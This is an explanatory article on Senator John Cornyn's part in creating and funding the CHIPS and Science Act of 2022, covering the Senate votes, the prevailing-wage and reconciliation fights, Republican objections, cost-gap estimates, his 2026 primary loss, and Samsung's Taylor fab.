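# John Cornyn and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

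## How the CHIPS programs were created and funded, 2020–2022

John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, entered the U.S. Senate in December 2002 and was his party's whip, its second-ranking leader there, from 2013 to 2019. In June 2020 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act, a bill to subsidize semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. Congress created the programs within seven months but did not fund them until nineteen months later, in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022.

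Chips are made in factories called fabs, short for fabrication plants. The American share of world chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *The Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors (FABS) Act*, though American companies still collected nearly half of the industry's revenue. The revenue share can exceed the production share because firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm design chips and pay other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung of South Korea had a near monopoly on making the most advanced chips for other companies.

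In July 2020, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told the Senate that chip factories had gone to Asia largely because governments there had covered much of the enormous and constant investment they need (Congressional Record, 2020). He said cheap labor explained little, since the factories employ few people relative to their cost. Cornyn made a similar case that day but focused on China, saying that its share of production had risen from zero to 16 percent since 2000. In later speeches he focused more on Taiwan, which he said made 63 percent of the most advanced chips and which China might invade or blockade.

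Congress usually creates and funds a program in two steps. An authorization law creates the program and tells an agency how to run it, often with a target or ceiling for spending. An appropriation then supplies the money. From January 2021 until August 2022, the CHIPS programs had an authorization but no appropriation. The Commerce Department could design a grant competition for chipmakers during that time, but it had no money to award.

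### The 2020 bill

The bill of June 10, 2020 relied on the tax code more than the eventual programs did. Its main provision, according to Senator Warner's office (2020), was a refundable investment tax credit worth 40 percent of what a company spent on a fab and its equipment. "Refundable" means that the Treasury pays the company the difference if the credit exceeds its tax bill. The rate would have stayed at 40 percent through 2024, then fallen to 30 percent in 2025, 20 percent in 2026, and zero in 2027, which would have given companies a strong reason to build early.

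A second provision set aside $10 billion for the Commerce Department to match incentives that a state or city offered a chipmaker. Peterson (2020) reported in *Lawmakers Propose Multibillion Dollar Semiconductor R&D Push* that the money was to come from tariff revenue. She put the research portion at about $15 billion, including $5 billion for an institute on chip packaging (the step that connects and encloses finished chips), $3 billion for a national technology center, and further sums for the National Science Foundation and the Energy and Defense departments.

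ProPublica's *CHIPS for America Act* (2020) lists eleven cosponsors, six of them Republicans. The list at BillTrack50 (2020) includes Todd Young of Indiana, who later became important to the effort, and Marsha Blackburn, Jim Risch and Marco Rubio. Blackburn, Risch and Rubio voted against the 2022 law that funded the programs.

Six weeks after introducing the bill, Cornyn offered a version of it as amendment 2244 to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress had passed every year for six decades. He had worked on the text with Warner, Chuck Schumer of New York and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. The Senate adopted the amendment on July 21 by 96 to 4, with Republicans Mike Lee, Rand Paul, Richard Shelby and Pat Toomey opposed. The House passed its own defense bill the same day with a similar amendment from Doris Matsui and Michael McCaul, according to EMSNow's *Federal Investments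 in U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Research Gain Steam in Congress*.

The amendment no longer included the tax credit. The summary that Senator Cornyn's office released after the vote describes a Commerce Department grant program for building and modernizing fabs, a defense partnership, and several research bodies, but no credit. The amendment also provided no money. Cotton told the Senate he regretted that funding had been put off, and Reed called the amendment a first step that contained no funding authorizations. Three days later, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) published a letter asking that the next COVID-19 relief bill include a refundable credit, $15 billion for grants, and another $15 billion for research over ten years. Cornyn and Warner received copies.

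The defense act became law on January 1, 2021. Its final chips portion had no funding and did not even set funding targets (Thomas, 2022, *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*). For the next two years, Cornyn cited the 96–4 vote as evidence that the Senate wanted the programs funded, but the evidence is weak because senators were voting on a program with no set cost. Cotton, who had argued for the amendment on the floor, later opposed both bills that funded the programs. So did Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, who had all voted yes in 2020.

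### USICA and the prevailing wage clause

A worldwide chip shortage in early 2021 shut down car plants and made funding the CHIPS programs a priority for the new Biden administration. Schumer, by then majority leader, attached the money to a larger package on competition with China instead of moving it by itself. Thomas regards that choice as the main reason the funding took so long. The package was built around the Endless Frontier Act, a bill Schumer had written with Young to expand the National Science Foundation. It became the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act (USICA) and included $52 billion in emergency money for the CHIPS programs.

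In a 2021 speech excerpted by his office, Cornyn said he preferred to fund programs through the Appropriations Committee and did not want bypassing it to become a habit, but that he was committed to getting this money. His main fight was over a clause the Senate Commerce Committee had added to the bill, which applied prevailing wage rules to fabs that received grants. These rules, known as Davis-Bacon after the 1931 law that introduced them, require builders to pay construction workers at least the local going rate as the Labor Department calculates it.

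Cornyn and Cotton offered amendment 1858 to strike the clause from the grant program. Cornyn argued for the amendment most fully in the Congressional Record's *Semiconductors* (2021). He said the clause would not change anyone's pay, because the industry already paid well. He thought it set a bad precedent by extending rules meant for public works to private construction. He also warned that it could lose the bill Republican votes.

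The first part of his argument is weaker than he made it sound. In that speech he cited what semiconductor manufacturers paid, but the clause covered the electricians and ironworkers who built the plants. He addressed those workers only in the short debate before the vote, when he said, without giving figures, that companies building fabs paid far above the prevailing wage. If he was right, the clause would also have cost the companies little beyond paperwork, leaving precedent as his substantive objection. But Congress had already gone further than he acknowledged, since the 2009 stimulus act applied the same rules to projects it assisted only in part.

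Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, replied that construction was hard and dangerous work in which competition tends to drive wages down, and that jobs created by federal money should pay fairly (*Endless Frontier Act*, Congressional Record, 2021). She added that wage requirements had long had support from both parties. Her examples were bridges and highways, so she did not address Cornyn's point about private factories.

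The amendment failed on June 8, 2021, by 42 to 58. Every Democrat opposed it, and so did eight Republicans: Roy Blunt, Shelley Moore Capito, Steve Daines, John Kennedy, Lisa Murkowski, Rob Portman, Rubio and Dan Sullivan. Young and Roger Wicker, the Republicans managing the bill, voted with Cornyn for the amendment.

Cornyn lost but still voted for the bill with the wage clause in it. He first joined 71 others in waiving a budget objection from Rick Scott of Florida, who said the bill would add more than $250 billion in spending without a way to pay for it. The Senate then adopted the substitute text, 68 to 32, and passed the bill by the same count. Nineteen Republicans voted yes. Some of the 32 opponents may have voted no because of the wage clause, but it did not defeat the bill as Cornyn had warned it might, and the 2022 law kept the wage rules.

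USICA still had no tax credit. Nine days after the vote, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mike Crapo of Idaho, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Finance Committee, introduced a separate bill, the Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors (FABS) Act, to create one. Cornyn was an original cosponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors Act* (2021) lists him fourth among its six sponsors, after Warner. LegiScan's *FABS Act* (2021) shows that Schumer and Cruz also cosponsored it.

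The FABS Act offered a flat 25 percent tax credit for fabs and chipmaking equipment. Companies could choose to receive the credit as a direct payment, which works much like the refundable credit in the 2020 bill. Congress used this design in 2022 but limited the credit to projects begun by the end of 2026. The Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* states that the law's credit derives from the Crapo–Wyden bill. Cornyn can therefore claim to have proposed a chip credit first and to have backed the one that passed, but Wyden and Crapo led the work on it.

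### The House bill and the conference

The House did not take up USICA. House Democrats wrote their own bill, the America COMPETES Act, which also funded the CHIPS programs, and passed it in early February 2022 with one Republican vote. Cornyn attacked the rest of the bill in a speech on February 3, published in the Congressional Record's *CHIPS for America Act* (2022).

He objected to $8 billion for a United Nations climate fund, which he said had already provided more than $100 million to China, the country the bill was supposed to counter. He also objected to new visa categories and looser limits on green cards, arguing that the committees responsible for immigration should consider them separately. He called the labor provisions a handout to unions. The bill expanded aid to workers who lose their jobs to imports but did not renew trade promotion authority, under which Congress votes on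 a trade agreement without amending it. Finally, he said Democratic committee chairs had refused to consult their Republican counterparts.

The two bills were somewhat closer than this suggests. Thomas found that the disagreements over research policy, which took up much of the text, mostly did not follow party lines, and that the hardest disputes were over trade and foreign relations. Cornyn had voted for the Senate bill even though it also contained a labor provision he disliked. He wanted the Senate text to serve as the template.

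A conference committee, made up of members from both chambers, had to settle the differences and negotiate a single text for each chamber to approve. By April, Cornyn was impatient. In the Congressional Record's *USICA* (2022), he complains that the House had taken eight months to return a bill and says he could not explain to constituents why a measure backed by the White House and both parties had not passed. He pointed to Samsung's plan for a fab in Taylor, Texas, as a sign of the investment the funding would bring. By his account, the conferees spent the early summer removing the House provisions he had listed. They had not finished when the talks stopped.

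### July 2022

The cause was a separate bill on climate, energy, taxes and drug prices. Schumer was trying to agree on it with Joe Manchin of West Virginia, the Democrat most reluctant to support such a bill. It was to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by simple majority. Democrats had enough votes for that, with 50 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, but not the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

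On June 30, 2022, the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wrote on Twitter that there would be "no bipartisan USICA" while Democrats pursued a partisan reconciliation bill. Axios' *McConnell threatens to kill China competition bill* (2022) described this as holding the China bill hostage. Roll Call's *McConnell threatens support for China bill, citing budget talks* (2022) noted that the threat came just after Senate Democrats announced that they had agreed among themselves on drug prices.

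Cornyn sided with McConnell, which meant delaying money he had sought for two years. On July 11 he said the chips funding had reached the five-yard line and Schumer had "tossed a grenade into the end zone." Senator Cornyn's office (2022) accused Schumer of jeopardizing the funding. Cornyn told Punchbowl News, which called him one of the chief Republican architects of USICA, that Schumer faced a "binary choice" between the two bills.

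This was a one-sided account of who was blocking whom, since Senate rules did not prevent both bills from moving and Republicans had made one depend on the other. Cornyn set out his argument for linking them a week later in the Congressional Record's *Semiconductors* (2022). Democrats could restore anything Republicans negotiated out of the China bill by putting it in the reconciliation bill, which they could pass without Republican votes. Concessions won in conference would then be worth little. That reasoning fits the climate money well but the immigration provisions less well, because reconciliation rules exclude most matters that are not budgetary.

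On July 14, with annual inflation at 9.1 percent, news broke that Manchin would not support the climate and tax provisions. That appeared to settle the matter, leaving Democrats with drug prices and health insurance subsidies. Cornyn wrote on Twitter that Sunday that the news would "green light" action on chips, according to a Fox News report quoted by BMORENews.

It was less clear how firmly Manchin had refused. He denied opposing the Democratic bill and said he would wait until August to decide, according to a Fox News headline that BMORENews reproduced. The historian Heather Cox Richardson (2022) similarly writes in *July 27, 2022* that he withheld support until new inflation figures came out.

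Cornyn told the Senate on July 18 that the tax-raising version of the reconciliation bill was "dead and buried." He said Democrats might still pass a smaller bill on drug prices and insurance subsidies, which he would oppose but could not stop. McConnell had insisted on no partisan reconciliation bill at all, but Cornyn was now willing to go ahead with the chips bill as long as the tax increases were gone.

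At that point Schumer planned a narrow bill with the $52 billion and a tax credit. On July 19 the Senate voted 64 to 34 to take it up, with Cornyn in favor and McConnell against (Congressional Record, *CHIPS Act of 2022*, 2022). Punchbowl News reported that morning that senators were already lobbying to add to the bill. Over the following week, most of the research provisions negotiated in conference went back in, and Schumer named the expanded bill CHIPS and Science.

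The Senate passed the bill on July 27 by 64 to 33, with McConnell now in favor. This table lists the Senate's votes on the programs from the start, and Cornyn voted yes in every one of these votes.

| Date | Question | Result | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2020 | Add the CHIPS programs to the defense bill | 96–4 | 49 |
| June 8, 2021 | Strike the prevailing wage clause | 42–58 | 42 |
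| June 8, 2021 | Waive the budget objection to USICA | 72–28 | 23 |
| June 8, 2021 | Pass USICA | 68–32 | 19 |
| July 19, 2022 | Take up the chips bill | 64–34 | 16 |
| July 27, 2022 | Waive the budget objection to the chips bill | 64–33 | 17 |
| July 27, 2022 | Pass the CHIPS and Science Act | 64–33 | 17 |

Most of the Republican support disappeared between the first and fourth votes, once money was involved. Crapo voted against the final bill even though it contained his tax credit.

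EY's *Senate passes $280 billion 'Chips-Plus' bill, 64-33* (2022) gives the total in its title, but much of that was authorization. The New American, a conservative magazine that opposed the law, lists five-year authorizations of $81 billion for the National Science Foundation, $67 billion for the Energy Department, $11 billion for Commerce and $9.7 billion for NIST, the government's standards institute. These add up to about $169 billion, nearly all of which would depend on later appropriations, as the CHIPS programs had. The chip funding was more certain, and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, put it at $76 billion over ten years. That implies roughly $24 billion for the 25 percent credit on top of the $52 billion.

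Senators were already assigning credit for the legislation before they voted on it. In the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), Schumer traced it to a 2019 conversation with Young in the Senate gym and said Cornyn and Warner became partners on the chip incentives a year later. Cantwell and Wicker also thanked Schumer and Young before Cornyn. But Cornyn said the next day that, in his mind, it had started with the bill he and Warner introduced in June 2020.

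Each account is accurate for a different half of the law. The grant programs came from the Cornyn–Warner bill, and Warner deserves as much credit for them as Cornyn. Schumer and Young originated the research half. Schumer also decided when and in what form the money would reach the floor, and his decisions both helped and hurt its chances. Richardson credits Young with rounding up the Republican votes at the end. Cornyn pressed for the funding repeatedly in speeches and voted for it each time, but he also helped delay it for part of July. Thomas calls him both a key shepherd of the money and the executor of McConnell's threat.

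About four hours after the vote, by Cornyn's reckoning, Manchin announced that he and Schumer had agreed on a reconciliation bill after all. The bill, which they called the Inflation Reduction Act, included tax provisions and $369 billion in climate-related spending. *Cornyn Blasts Manchin’s New Build Back Broke Bill* (2022), published by Cornyn's office the same day, argued that tax increases would deepen a recession. In a speech on July 28, Cornyn called the deal a betrayal and "an absolute declaration of political warfare."

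The charge depends on what Democrats had told him. According to the Congressional Record's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2022), he said that some Senate Democrats, including members of Schumer's staff, had privately assured Republicans that the tax and climate provisions were no longer under consideration. Without naming the senders, he read out messages from Democratic senators who said they were shocked and one from a cabinet member who claimed to have known nothing.

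If Cornyn described the assurances accurately, he had reason to feel deceived. Manchin's public position supports him less. Cornyn himself quoted Manchin as wanting to wait for the July inflation and interest rate figures, which was a request for delay, and before the Senate took up the chips bill, Manchin had denied being opposed. Cornyn also argued that nobody could draft 725 pages in four hours, so Manchin and Schumer must have been working throughout. They had clearly been working before the announcement, but E&E News' *GOP offers offramp in chips vs. reconciliation fight* had reported their talks on climate and energy earlier in July, before the apparent break, and much of the text could date from then.

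The deal came too late to affect the Senate vote, but the House had not yet voted. House Republican leaders urged their members to vote no. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, had helped shape the bill and said he supported its contents, but voted against it because of the reconciliation package. The House passed the bill on July 28, 243 to 187, with 24 Republicans in favor. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022.

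## Republican objections to chip subsidies and Cornyn's replies

Six weeks after introducing the 2020 bill, Cornyn spoke at an online event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said federal support for chipmakers was "a little bit uncomfortable" for people who had grown up believing in free markets. But he said the world had changed, pointing to South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Germany, which already invested in the industry. Breaking Defense's report on the event also quoted his cosponsor, Warner, who was more at ease. Warner called the plan industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, and said the same approach could serve 5G networks, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and hypersonics.

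Most Senate Republicans voted against the subsidies in 2022. Several of them, along with conservative groups and newspapers, raised the free-market objections that Cornyn had hinted at.

### Whether companies would have built anyway

On February 3, 2022, the Wall Street Journal's editorial board criticized the House and Senate bills under the headline "The Be More Like China Act." It noted that the Pentagon already offered incentives to make advanced chips in the United States and that TSMC was building a $12 billion plant in Arizona. Cornyn replied the same day in a speech printed in the Congressional Record. He said TSMC was building in Arizona because it expected Congress to fund the grants. He believed the board had confused the CHIPS programs with a Pentagon program that secured chips for weapons such as the F-35 fighter and was too narrow to supply the wider economy.

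TSMC chose Arizona before the funding bill Cornyn cited existed, so the dates do not fit his explanation of the plant. In May 2020, the industry analyst Scotten Jones compared the cost of running a TSMC fab in Arizona with the cost in Taiwan (Jones, 2021, *TSMC Arizona Fab Cost Revisited*). The plan was therefore public a month before Cornyn and Warner introduced their bill, and a year before the Senate voted for the $52 billion. TSMC may still have hoped for federal help from the start, and the prospect of grants may have kept the project going.

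His answer on the Pentagon is stronger, although some of his examples weaken it. He illustrated the security risk by telling the Senate that each interceptor in Israel's Iron Dome missile defense system contains 750 chips, but the Pentagon scheme was intended for weapons. His point holds better for the power grid, phone networks and water treatment plants, which he also mentioned.

The Journal's board later added figures on investment, which The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted. TSMC had tripled its capital spending between 2019 and 2022, Intel had nearly doubled its own during the pandemic, and Samsung had raised its ten-year investment plan by more than 30 percent. The board concluded the shortage might soon become a glut. This was a good reply to anyone who wanted subsidies to end the shortage, but Cornyn was concerned with where the fabs would go, and company-wide spending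 shows little about that. He told the Senate in July 2022 that another fab overseas would do nothing for American security.

He also warned that companies would build in Europe or elsewhere if Congress did not act within weeks. He relied on Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and on chip executives, whose companies stood to receive the money. TSMC has since committed another $100 billion to Arizona and says customer demand justifies the higher costs, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*. This gives the Journal's argument some support, but it is not conclusive because TSMC made the commitment after Congress had created the grants and the tax credit.

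### How large the cost gap is

Cornyn's economic argument was that chipmaking costs more in the United States than in Asia and that federal incentives should close the gap. In February 2022 he said it cost roughly 30 percent more to build a chip plant in the United States. In July, in another speech in the Congressional Record, he cited a TSMC estimate that making advanced chips cost about 30 percent less in Taiwan.

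The two statements imply different American costs for the same fab. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion in Taiwan. If it costs 30 percent more in the United States, the American cost is $13 billion, a difference of $3 billion. If it costs 30 percent less in Taiwan than in the United States, the American cost is $10 billion divided by 0.7, or about $14.3 billion, a difference of $4.3 billion.

Supporters of the law outside Congress have also mixed figures for how much less fabs cost abroad with figures for how much more they cost in the United States. *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies*, from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that building a fab costs about 30 percent less in Asia and 50 percent less in China. It then cites a study that found American costs 25 to 50 percent higher over ten years. A fab that costs 50 percent less in China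 would cost twice as much in the United States, not 50 percent more.

Cornyn's February figure matches a 2020 estimate from the consultancy BCG, which worked with the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby. BCG counted the full cost of owning a fab for ten years. Independent analysts have found smaller gaps, though they measured different things. Jones's 2020 comparison covered operating costs and isolated the effect of the country where a fab is located. The research firm TechInsights looked at what TSMC spends to process a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made. The table applies each percentage to a Taiwanese cost of $10 billion.

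| Source | What it compares | Stated gap | U.S. cost if Taiwan's is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornyn, February 2022 | Building a fab | U.S. 30% higher | $13.0 billion |
| Cornyn, July 2022, citing TSMC | Making advanced chips | Taiwan 30% lower | $14.3 billion |
| BCG, 2020 | Owning a fab for ten years | U.S. 30% higher | $13.0 billion |
| Jones, 2020 | Operating a fab | U.S. 3.4% higher | $10.3 billion |
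| TechInsights, 2025 | Processing a wafer at TSMC | U.S. less than 10% higher | Less than $11.0 billion |

TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) argues that most commentators had misunderstood the cost difference between Arizona and Taiwan. TSMC paid far more than usual to build in Arizona because it was starting at a new site with an inexperienced workforce. The company puts American construction costs at four to five times Taiwan's. Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive* explains that equipment makes up most of the cost of production, so wafers made in a very expensive building can still cost close to what they do in Taiwan.

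The BCG and TechInsights estimates may also conflict less than they seem to. BCG attributed 40 to 70 percent of its 30 percent cost gap to government incentives. Excluding incentives leaves a gap of 9 to 18 percent, and the low end is close to the TechInsights figure. McKinsey names higher wages and slower construction as the main reasons American fabs cost more to build and run.

Cornyn's claim that the grants would "level the playing field" is more persuasive if much of the gap comes from other governments' subsidies. Representative Michael McCaul's office replied to a Journal editorial by circulating an article that made the same argument, that the United States had to offset foreign subsidies or abandon the field. But a gap caused by foreign subsidies could widen again if other governments raise them.

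### Grants, tax credits and the taxpayer's return

Ted Cruz, the other senator from Texas, wanted the government to encourage chip factories but objected to grants. After the Senate vote in July 2022, he told The Texas Tribune that he favored using the tax code, but that giving billions directly to massive corporations "invites cronyism and corruption." In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Owe It To Taxpayers To Get Domestic Chips Manufacturing Right*, from a later hearing, he says he was proud to support the tax credit but voted against the law because the $52 billion in subsidies would have bureaucrats "picking winners and losers."

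Any company that meets the conditions can claim a tax credit, but officials choose who gets a grant and how much. Cruz objected to officials having this discretion at all. Cornyn had some sympathy with this view. His 2020 bill relied mainly on a credit, and he called the 2022 package "market-based incentives." By March 2023 he was urging the Commerce Department to use its discretion well by awarding grants on merit alone, without favoring companies for their relations with labor unions.

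Cornyn's February cost figure also supports Cruz's argument. A 25 percent credit on a $13 billion fab would be worth $3.25 billion, enough to cover the $3 billion gap without a grant. On a $14.3 billion fab, the credit would be worth about $3.6 billion, leaving a gap of about $700 million. The case for grants is stronger if the 30 percent figure covers ten years of ownership, as in BCG's estimate, because the credit applies to buildings and equipment but not to operating costs.

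Some Republicans opposed even the tax credit. Kevin Brady of Texas, the senior Republican on the House Ways and Means Committee, pointed out that China was trying to dominate ten industries and said it made no sense to give tax breaks to one and cede the other nine. The committee's *For the Same Cost as CHIPS Tax Subsidies* (2022) quotes him alongside a Journal editorial arguing that the same money could double the tax credit for research and development. By Brady's reasoning, Cruz was also picking winners, because he had chosen the industry and let the market choose only the companies.

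At a March 2022 hearing with chip executives, Rick Scott objected that taxpayers would get nothing back, asking, "Where is the return?" (The Washington Times, 2022). Intel's chief executive, Patrick Gelsinger, answered that states would gain revenue and that the subsidies were also meant to bring the industry back from Asia and strengthen national defense. Scott then compared companies that had invested in China to people who buy a house in a bad neighborhood, and said they should not expect a bailout.

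Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, called the bill "corporate welfare" on the day the House passed it (Murray, Siegel and colleagues, 2022, *24 House Republicans break with leadership*). Bernie Sanders opposed it from the left for the same reason. Intel was a good example for them because it had operating income of $19.5 billion in 2021 (Carpenter, 2022, *CHIPS Act opponents are making a final push to kill the bill*).

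High profits do not refute Cornyn's point about location, because a profitable company still has reason to build where costs are lowest. He also did not promise taxpayers a financial return. He told a Dallas television station that July that the risk of losing Asian supply to a disaster, a pandemic or a war over Taiwan was "just unacceptable." This treats the subsidy as a kind of insurance, which can be worth buying even if it never pays out. But a buyer needs to know how much is covered, and Cornyn did not estimate in either of his 2022 speeches on the subject how much of Taiwan's output the new American fabs could replace.

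The government could have sought a return by taking shares in the companies, as the Trump administration later did with Intel. ITIF opposed the Intel plan because issuing new shares to the government would dilute the company's stock and make it harder to raise capital. Meeting Scott's demand this way would therefore have undone some of the subsidy's benefit.

Another question was how long the payments would last. In *Cornyn Praises Senate Passage of CHIPS Funding* (2022), from his office, Senator John Cornyn says the money will "kick start" domestic production. Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Fortune that the country would have to commit billions every year to have even a small chance of success. Kumar's warning fits the cost estimates better than Cornyn's claim, because a one-time grant can help build a fab but does not remove the wage differences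 or foreign subsidies that will affect where a company builds the next one.

### The comparison with China

The Journal, in its headline, accused Congress of copying China, the rival it wanted to beat. Cornyn answered that charge most directly in a March 2023 speech in the Congressional Record. He said that China props up favored industries to protect its domestic producers, while the CHIPS programs safeguard a supply chain essential to the American economy and national security. Stephen Ezell of ITIF had similarly argued in *Incentives Essential to Ensuring America Possesses a Leading Semiconductor Industry* (2022) that the programs differed from China's subsidies in kind, scope and intent.

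Cornyn's distinction depends on the government's motive, which makes it hard to use as a limit. Chinese officials could also describe chips as essential to their economy and security. In the same speech, Cornyn named rare earth elements and active drug ingredients as other dependencies on China that the United States had to address. He named both again in June 2026 and added mining and processing. He did not say each needed a program like the one for chips, but his reasoning would support one for each.

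Cornyn's speeches suggest a narrower test for subsidies. In 2022 he contrasted chips with toys and other consumer items, which he thought the country could safely import. He also said that a chip shortage, unlike a shortage of masks or hand sanitizer, could not be solved quickly. A test based on these remarks would limit subsidies to goods that the country cannot do without, buys from a vulnerable source and cannot soon replace. That would exclude most industries, but it would not limit the amount or duration of the spending.

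Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, welcomed the argument's wider reach, saying it would hold for communications equipment, rare earths and biopharmaceuticals. He thought Republican opposition to the law centered on its guardrails, the rules that barred grant recipients from making new high-tech investments in China, more than on free markets. Many Republicans thought Democrats had weakened those rules at the chipmakers' request. Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, said he would be "all in" if the money stayed in America.

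Cass was right about some of the opposition but overstated its share. The Heritage Foundation also objected to the law's effect on debt and inflation, while Cruz and McCarthy opposed subsidies in principle. Scott made both arguments at the same hearing.

### From shortages to artificial intelligence

Cornyn's reasons for the subsidies changed with events. In July 2020, according to his office, he said COVID-19 had shown how vulnerable American supply chains were, and he called the lack of domestic chipmaking one of the biggest weaknesses. In February 2022 he still talked about empty car lots and missing Christmas gifts, but he also compared a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to a Soviet closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the route for Middle Eastern oil. By March 2023 he said that if China invaded Taiwan, empty car lots would be "the least of our worries."

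AI was a minor theme in these speeches until 2026. In a June floor speech, published by his office as *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026), Senator John Cornyn said the country needs advanced chips to fuel data centers and train AI. He went further in a July op-ed for the Dallas Morning News, *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China* (Cornyn, 2026), arguing that whoever can make powerful chips quickly and at a reasonable price will dominate AI. He called the two chip laws "fortuitous investments," which suggests that he did not have the AI boom in mind when he proposed them.

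His figures do not fully support the new argument. He wrote that the United States was slightly ahead of China in chip design but had fallen behind in building fabs, and that Taiwan makes 90 percent of the most advanced chips. On that last measure, the United States trails Taiwan, not China. American companies can develop AI with Taiwanese chips for as long as they can buy them. Domestic fabs would matter most if China cut off that supply, the danger Cornyn had described since 2022. AI makes such a cutoff more damaging, but it is not a separate reason for the subsidies.

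He also returned to the industrial policy charge in the op-ed, writing that the law was meant to spur investment and not to create a "government command economy" like China's. This distinction is firmer than his 2023 one because it concerns what the government does rather than why. Under the CHIPS programs, private companies decide whether to apply and what to build.

### The 2026 primary

Cornyn's support for the law was a potential liability when he sought a fifth term. In March 2025 he defended the law after President Trump criticized it, while Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and a Trump ally, was considering running against him. The San Antonio Current described the timing as precarious.

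At least one conservative outlet used Cornyn's vote for the act against him. The Federalist published *10 Times John Cornyn Betrayed Trump And MAGA* (2026) two days after the first round of the primary. Its last item criticizes his votes for Biden-era spending, including the CHIPS and Science Act, and quotes the campaign group Heritage Action, which said the law "blends corporate welfare with industrial policy." But the same item concedes that Cornyn was hardly an outlier on spending among Republicans in Congress.

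The CHIPS Act does not appear to have been a major issue for Cornyn's opponents. The Texas Tribune reported that Representative Wesley Hunt, who finished third, attacked Cornyn over Trump, Ukraine and guns, and that Paxton's runoff advertisements portrayed Cornyn as a relic who was weak on conservative causes and an ally of Democrats. In its account of the result, The Texas Tribune (2026) named aid to Ukraine and the 2022 gun safety law as Cornyn's two biggest recent departures from the Trump wing of the party.

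Cornyn led the first round by 1.5 percentage points, but Trump endorsed Paxton a week before the runoff on May 26. Paxton won 63.8 percent of more than 1.38 million votes, according to *Ken Paxton cruises to big win against incumbent Sen. John Cornyn* (Schneider, 2026). No Texas senator had lost to a member of his own party since 1970. In November, Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. Cornyn remains in office until early January 2027. He no longer had a primary to win when he made his June speech and wrote his July op-ed.

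## Cornyn's claims about the Samsung and Texas Instruments factories

In his June 2026 floor speech, published by his office, Cornyn said he valued the CHIPS and Science Act most for the investment it had produced in Texas. "We used this funding to build new semiconductor fabs," he said, naming Samsung and Texas Instruments. Both companies had announced those fabs in November 2021, almost nine months before President Biden signed the law.

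### Samsung in Taylor

In January 2021, Samsung, which already had a plant in Austin, began choosing a site for another American fab. It chose Taylor, a small city nearby, over New York State, Phoenix and Austin, according to fDi Intelligence. Williamson County, which includes Taylor, approved an incentive package in September 2021.

Cornyn joined Samsung's leaders on November 23 when they announced a $17 billion plant. According to *Governor Abbott Announces New $17 Billion Samsung Manufacturing Facility in Taylor* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2021), the plant would create more than 2,000 high-tech jobs and start production in the second half of 2024. The White House also claimed credit. *Statement by NEC Director Brian Deese and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021) called the announcement "the result of sustained work by the administration." Kinam Kim, who ran Samsung's chip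 division, thanked the administration and Congress for bipartisan support of federal chip incentives, which Congress had not yet funded (Samsung, 2021).

In an April 2022 Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record, Cornyn presented Samsung's Taylor project as a preview of what funding from the pending bill could do. He repeated the figure of 2,000 direct jobs and said suppliers would multiply the benefit. He also said the bill would make about $3 billion available for each new or expanded fab, and he expected more announcements like Samsung's once Congress passed it.

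The Commerce Department offered Samsung a preliminary award of up to $6.4 billion in April 2024. In exchange, Samsung would invest more than $40 billion in Texas, adding a second fab and an advanced packaging plant, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn Applauds $6.4B CHIPS Funding Announcement for Samsung in Texas* (2024). The final award, on December 20, 2024, was up to $4.745 billion toward an investment of more than $37 billion. NIST, the Commerce Department institute that houses the CHIPS programs, listed two fabs for advanced processors and a research fab in Taylor, plus an expansion in Austin, but no longer listed the packaging plant.

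The department attributed the cut to market conditions and Samsung's smaller plans, according to a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *US finalizes up to $6.35 billion in chips awards for Samsung Electronics* (2024). Samsung's planned investment fell by about 8 percent, but its grant fell by 26 percent. At the April ratio of grant to investment, a $37 billion project would have received about $5.9 billion, so the smaller plans explain only roughly $500 million of the $1.7 billion cut.

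The final award is also below the $3 billion per fab that Cornyn mentioned. Even if Samsung spent the whole grant on the two main Taylor fabs, each would receive less than $2.4 billion. The separate tax credit could bring the total above his figure.

By the time of the final award, the first fab had missed its 2024 production target, and Samsung had reportedly withdrawn staff from the site after repeated delays (DatacenterDynamics). The site's prospects improved in 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its AI6 chips in Texas. In July 2026, a Samsung engineer wrote that the Taylor fab would also make Tesla's AI5 chip, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). Samsung will use its 2-nanometer process, its newest chipmaking technology.

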